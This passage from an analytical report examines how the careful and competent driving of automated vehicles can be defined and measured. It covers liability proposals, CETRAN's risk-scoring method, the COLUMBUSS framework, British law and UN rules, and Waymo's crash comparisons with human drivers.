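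The British public seems to agree with Walsh. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people for *Driverless Futures*, and 86% agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself". Only 46% of a separate group of 80 experts agreed, though the researchers had recruited this group partly through their own contacts. Among the public, 86% also wanted self-driving vehicles to follow the same rules as everyone else, and 77% wanted them to drive more cautiously than people. When asked how safe the vehicles should be, 61% chose either "much safer than the safest human driver" or never causing a serious collision. Both standards are stricter than the focus group's third aim.

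One argument against labels is that people may bully a car they know to be cautious. Stanton and colleagues mention a Waymo car that got stuck on a slip road because other drivers would not let it merge. They also report that Volvo decided not to mark its prototypes for fear of such abuse. TRL tested this with 60 people, who each did ten simulator drives in which they crossed a junction or overtook a slow vehicle. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, most of them behaved as usual around automated vehicles. Some pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but they did not necessarily cut in front of automated vehicles more readily than human-driven ones. Drivers in a simulator risk nothing however they behave, so this is only weak evidence that labels are harmless.

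### A duty of care for the computer driver

Koopman opposed using a driving test to decide whether software may drive on public roads, but he later supported holding software to the standard of a human driver. Widen and Koopman (2023) proposed in *Winning the Imitation Game* that US legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver". A person injured by an automated vehicle could then sue its manufacturer for negligence, much as they would sue a careless motorist. The manufacturer could still argue that the injured person was partly to blame. The federal government would continue to regulate vehicles, and the states would continue to regulate drivers.

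The title borrows Turing's name for his test, but the proposal uses the legal standard and does not require anyone to mistake the software for a person. Under Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the computer driver is negligent if it fails to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023) stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the model is a reasonable driver rather than an average one. That reasonable driver is close to the focus group's competent and careful driver.

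A court would apply the standard to one incident at a time, so it would not need 275 million miles of evidence. If an automated car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the manufacturer would be liable even if its fleet crashes half as often as human drivers. But a court acts only after somebody has suffered harm. Widen and Koopman rely on the prospect of paying damages to make manufacturers careful beforehand, whereas the focus group wanted to catch bad driving before it hurt anyone.

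Koopman and Widen also require more than careful driving before they call an automated vehicle acceptably safe. The vehicle must cause less harm overall than human drivers do in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable people. It must also conform to the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators on particular risks as well as total risk, and meet ethical concerns, including fairness. A car could therefore drive without negligence on every monitored journey and still fail these requirements because its makers had neglected the engineering standards that Koopman wanted in 2016.

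## Whether careful and competent driving can be measured

A driving examiner can judge whether driving is careful, but examiners cannot continuously monitor every automated vehicle. The focus group's permit would therefore need a safety metric for distinguishing careful from careless driving, and a threshold for that metric. The projects in FGAI4AD-03 were early attempts to find such a metric and threshold.

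### A risk score from Singapore

CETRAN, a test centre for automated vehicles in Singapore, tried to give every moment of a drive a single risk score. Existing metrics each suited one kind of encounter with one other road user, but a car may be following a van, passing a parked lorry and approaching a pedestrian all at once. CETRAN's method, as ITU describes it in FGAI4AD-03, has five steps:

1. Classify the car's interaction with each road user nearby.
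2. Give each interaction a risk from 1 (very safe) to 4 (high risk), using a metric that suits its type.
3. Adjust the risk for how severe a collision would be. Pedestrians and cyclists are the most vulnerable, and a side impact is more often fatal than a head-on one at the same speed.
4. Choose a weight for all the risks except the highest, based on the car's speed and the number of road users around it.
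5. Add the weighted risks to the highest one.

These are the bands for the second step:

| Interaction | Metric | Very safe (1) | Safe (2) | Low risk (3) | High risk (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing something stationary | Gap to the side | over 1.5 m | 1–1.5 m | 0.5–1 m | under 0.5 m |
| Moving alongside | Gap to the side | over 2 m | 1.5–2 m | 1–1.5 m | under 1 m |
| Following | Time to collision | over 5.5 s | 3–5.5 s | 2–3 s | under 2 s |
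| Crossing paths | Difference in arrival times | over 3 s | 2–3 s | 1.5–2 s | under 1.5 s |

If a car would reach a crossing point in 6 seconds and a cyclist would reach it in 7, the 1-second difference counts as high risk. The method can then change the rating to very safe, because the car still has plenty of time to react.

The last two steps amount to this formula:

*total risk = highest risk + weight × (sum of all risks − highest risk)*

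If three road users pose risks of 4, 2 and 1, and the lower two risks are weighted at 10%, the total is 4 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 4.3. A plain average would be 2.3, which looks safe even though the car may be about to hit someone. CETRAN had tried a weighted average but abandoned it because it diluted the highest risk. Three pedestrians at risk 3 and one object at risk 4 came out at about 3.1.

Adding the risks can overstate the danger in a crowd. With the same 10% weight, thirty road users who each pose a risk of 1 would give a total of 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, which is close to high risk even though every interaction is very safe. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights. CETRAN called its risk zones an initial recommendation.

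Several of the thresholds came from Singapore's handbooks for learner drivers and its national standard for automated vehicles. CETRAN filled in others itself, such as the 2 metres for a vehicle moving alongside. It said scientific studies still had to validate them.

### What the score missed

CETRAN applied the method to two simulations and two real drives:

| Drive | Who or what drove | Average risk | Peak risk |
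|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation of a left turn | A preset path | 1.83 | 4.08 |
| Detailed simulation of a left turn | Apollo driving software | 1.20 | 4.0 |
| Test track | A person | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Public roads, about 25 minutes | A person | 1.6 | 4.9 |

On the track and the public roads, a person drove a Mitsubishi electric car while Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, only detected the car's surroundings. CETRAN therefore scored software as a driver only in simulation. There, Apollo slowed down for the pedestrian and got a lower average than the preset car, but the comparison is unreliable because Apollo's scenario had two fewer cars and a pedestrian who walked less than a third as fast.

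The averages also hide brief dangers. CETRAN's formula keeps several low risks from masking a high one at the same moment, but an average over 25 minutes can still hide a dangerous second among hundreds of safe ones. The track and road drives have the same average despite their different peaks. CETRAN advised assessors to look at the whole graph and the time spent in each band as well. A sudden fall from high risk to very safe, for instance, can show that a near miss has just happened.

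The most relevant trial was a staged version of the Molly problem on the test track, in which two pedestrians crossed the road. The driver stopped courteously for the first, but at the second crossing both the driver and the pedestrian behaved carelessly. A test of careful driving has to distinguish between these two kinds of driving. The score fell once the car had stopped, but overall it "did not show enough differentiation in risk" between the two events.

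One reason may be that the method uses only positions and movements, not traffic rules or road layout. At roundabout exits, it treated oncoming cars as collision risks even though they were in their own lanes. It gives no score when nobody else is near, so a car that ran a red light at an empty junction would not be penalised. Apollo's detection caused further errors. For example, it mistook a bus stop for a vehicle and missed pedestrians.

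The Smart Mobility Living Lab in London could check for such omissions from outside the vehicle. It has more than 300 roadside cameras along 24 km of public road. In one project, its software picked out moments when a pedestrian was present and a vehicle braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. This method can reveal an emergency that a vehicle's own sensors missed, but only where there are cameras. But hard braking may mean either that the driver noticed the pedestrian too late or that the pedestrian stepped out without warning.

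### Scoring what the driver does about risk

The Dutch project COLUMBUSS, which planned to put automated buses into ordinary traffic, objected to metrics based on distance alone. Risk is high in a dangerous street whoever is driving, so the project wanted to measure how far the driver reduces it. Its method, the Safety States Framework, combines three scores:

- The safety state score forecasts how risky the situation will become if the driver carries on as before.
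- The driver safety score counts faults and violations.
- The pilot mitigation score compares the forecast with what happened after the driver acted, and ranks the result against other drivers as a percentile.

If a driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian and hits a fence, a count of collisions would record only a failure, but the framework would also give credit for avoiding the worse collision. It could also mark down careless driving on a quiet road. This is closer to the legal meaning of care than CETRAN's score is. However, FGAI4AD-03 describes the calculation only in words, so another team could not reproduce it from the report.

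COLUMBUSS planned to begin with shadow driving, during which an automatic examiner would score both the bus driver and the software in the background. The software would take control once it matched a reference model built from human bus drivers. If its driving later became unacceptably worse than theirs, it would return to supervised or shadow driving. This plan is much like the permit the focus group proposed in 2019, but applied to a bus.

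The report lists its editor, Jorrit Kuipers, under the affiliation "robotTUNER – Green Dino". Green Dino makes the driving simulators from which the framework grew, and robotTUNER had applied for patents on the assessment system. The report recommends improving the framework and says that making it a standard would speed up the commercial use of automated vehicles. The recommendation may be sound, but the report's editor was affiliated with companies that had an interest in the framework's adoption.

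The evidence that ITU cites for the driver safety score comes from human drivers. A clinical study linked the score to the amount of alcohol in drivers' blood, but a score that detects drunkenness in people may not detect a fault in a neural network. Kuipers found that learners who had at least eight simulator lessons with automatic feedback on where they looked later had a 36.8% lower accident risk than those who took only road lessons. That result supports the training more than the score. It also depends partly on tracking the driver's head, which doesn't apply to software with sensors on every side.

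The three project teams acknowledged that they had no validated method and no proof of their concepts. COLUMBUSS had a prototype in a bus and truck simulator and another in a small vehicle that drove at low speed.

### Which human?

Even a perfect metric would need a human to compare the software with. COLUMBUSS required software to be at least equal to its human peers, and rejected the industry's aim of being twice as safe. It argued that society would accept this standard more easily because people already have to pass tests of competence. But the standard depends on which peers are chosen. In Green Dino's simulators, a score of 5.5 means that 45% of students made fewer mistakes and 55% made more. Students repeat a lesson if they score below 5.0, so the pass mark is roughly the middle of the class. The middle of a group of professional bus drivers would be a much higher standard, but it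 would still change with the skill of the group.

The focus group's own ethics report, FGAI4AD-02, is less confident that matching human drivers would be enough. It doubts whether society would accept automated vehicles only a little better than the average driver, even if they reduced deaths and injuries. Such vehicles might also cause new kinds of collision that people find unacceptable. A fleet that halved road deaths could still lose public support if it sometimes hit people whom any human driver would have seen.

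The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, faced the same choice and considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and safer overall than the average driver. According to the UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Law Commissions recommended that the government choose the standard.

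### British law

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, as the law firm CMS notes in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires a Statement of Safety Principles, meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make Britain's roads safer. Ministers must use the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

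A draft that the government published on 17 June 2026 set the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The government argued that this was already better than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also argued that a higher standard would go beyond international rules and might delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found "equivalent" unambitious, and a study by DG Cities suggested that a higher standard could greatly increase public support. But industry respondents pointed out that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured.

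The government chose careful and competent driving as its standard, but *Automated vehicles* acknowledges that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of it. Participants in six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, though they could easily describe the behaviour they expected. The draft therefore lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The principles describe how a careful driver behaves but set no limit on how often a vehicle may fall short.

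The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain had too few automated vehicles to provide evidence for one, and police records of collisions were incomplete in some areas. Collision figures would also arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle. Instead, the government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is plausible, but confirming it requires results from the road.

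The British agency that runs driving tests worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilots. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch authority RDW is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That standard is well above the one for an ordinary licence, and examiners already know how to recognise it. But examiners sometimes disagree with one another, and they can't watch every vehicle in a fleet.

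The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft, calling it a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to defining competent driving in measurable terms. It includes a mathematical model of a driver who takes a fixed time to react when another car cuts in and can then brake only up to a certain limit. The software should avoid any collision that the modelled driver would avoid.

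Suppose the modelled driver takes 1 second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a car travelling 10 metres per second slower cuts in ahead. The gap shrinks by 10 metres before braking begins and by another 10² ÷ (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres before the speeds match. The software would therefore have to avoid a crash whenever the gap was more than about 16 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that distance would be about 21 metres, so the standard of competence depends on the reaction time chosen.

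The newer UN rules cover automated driving much more broadly. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted them on 24 June 2026. The British government expected them to take effect in early 2027. A week before the vote, it quoted a draft that called for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". This is close to the focus group's third aim, but the draft called it a "general concept", and manufacturers must prove safety mainly by other means. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that they must have audited safety processes, test credibly and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their vehicles in service and report on them.

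These requirements combine the engineering checks Koopman wanted with the continuing assessment the focus group wanted. The FIA, the international motoring federation, nevertheless described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### A fleet compared with human drivers

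By January 2025 the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel, enough to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data that Waymo provided, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

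This is strong evidence that the fleet was safer than average human drivers where it operated. It does not directly compare the fleet with careful and competent drivers, but the margin is large. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, a fleet at 15% of the average would still have 70% fewer than careful drivers. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the American rate used in the mileage calculation, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. The draft British principles would also require any comparison to be with sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers in similar places.

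Some of the evidence comes closer to the legal standard. According to the consultation, one operator compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. This comparison can show whether the software reacts better than an attentive person in the same emergency, but not necessarily whether a careful person would have avoided the emergency.

Suppose a child runs out 6 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 29 km/h past a row of parked cars. Driving software that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would hit the child at about 7 km/h. An attentive person who needs 0.8 seconds to react would hit the child at 29 km/h. If the same person had already slowed to 18 km/h because children might be hidden behind the cars, they would stop just in time.
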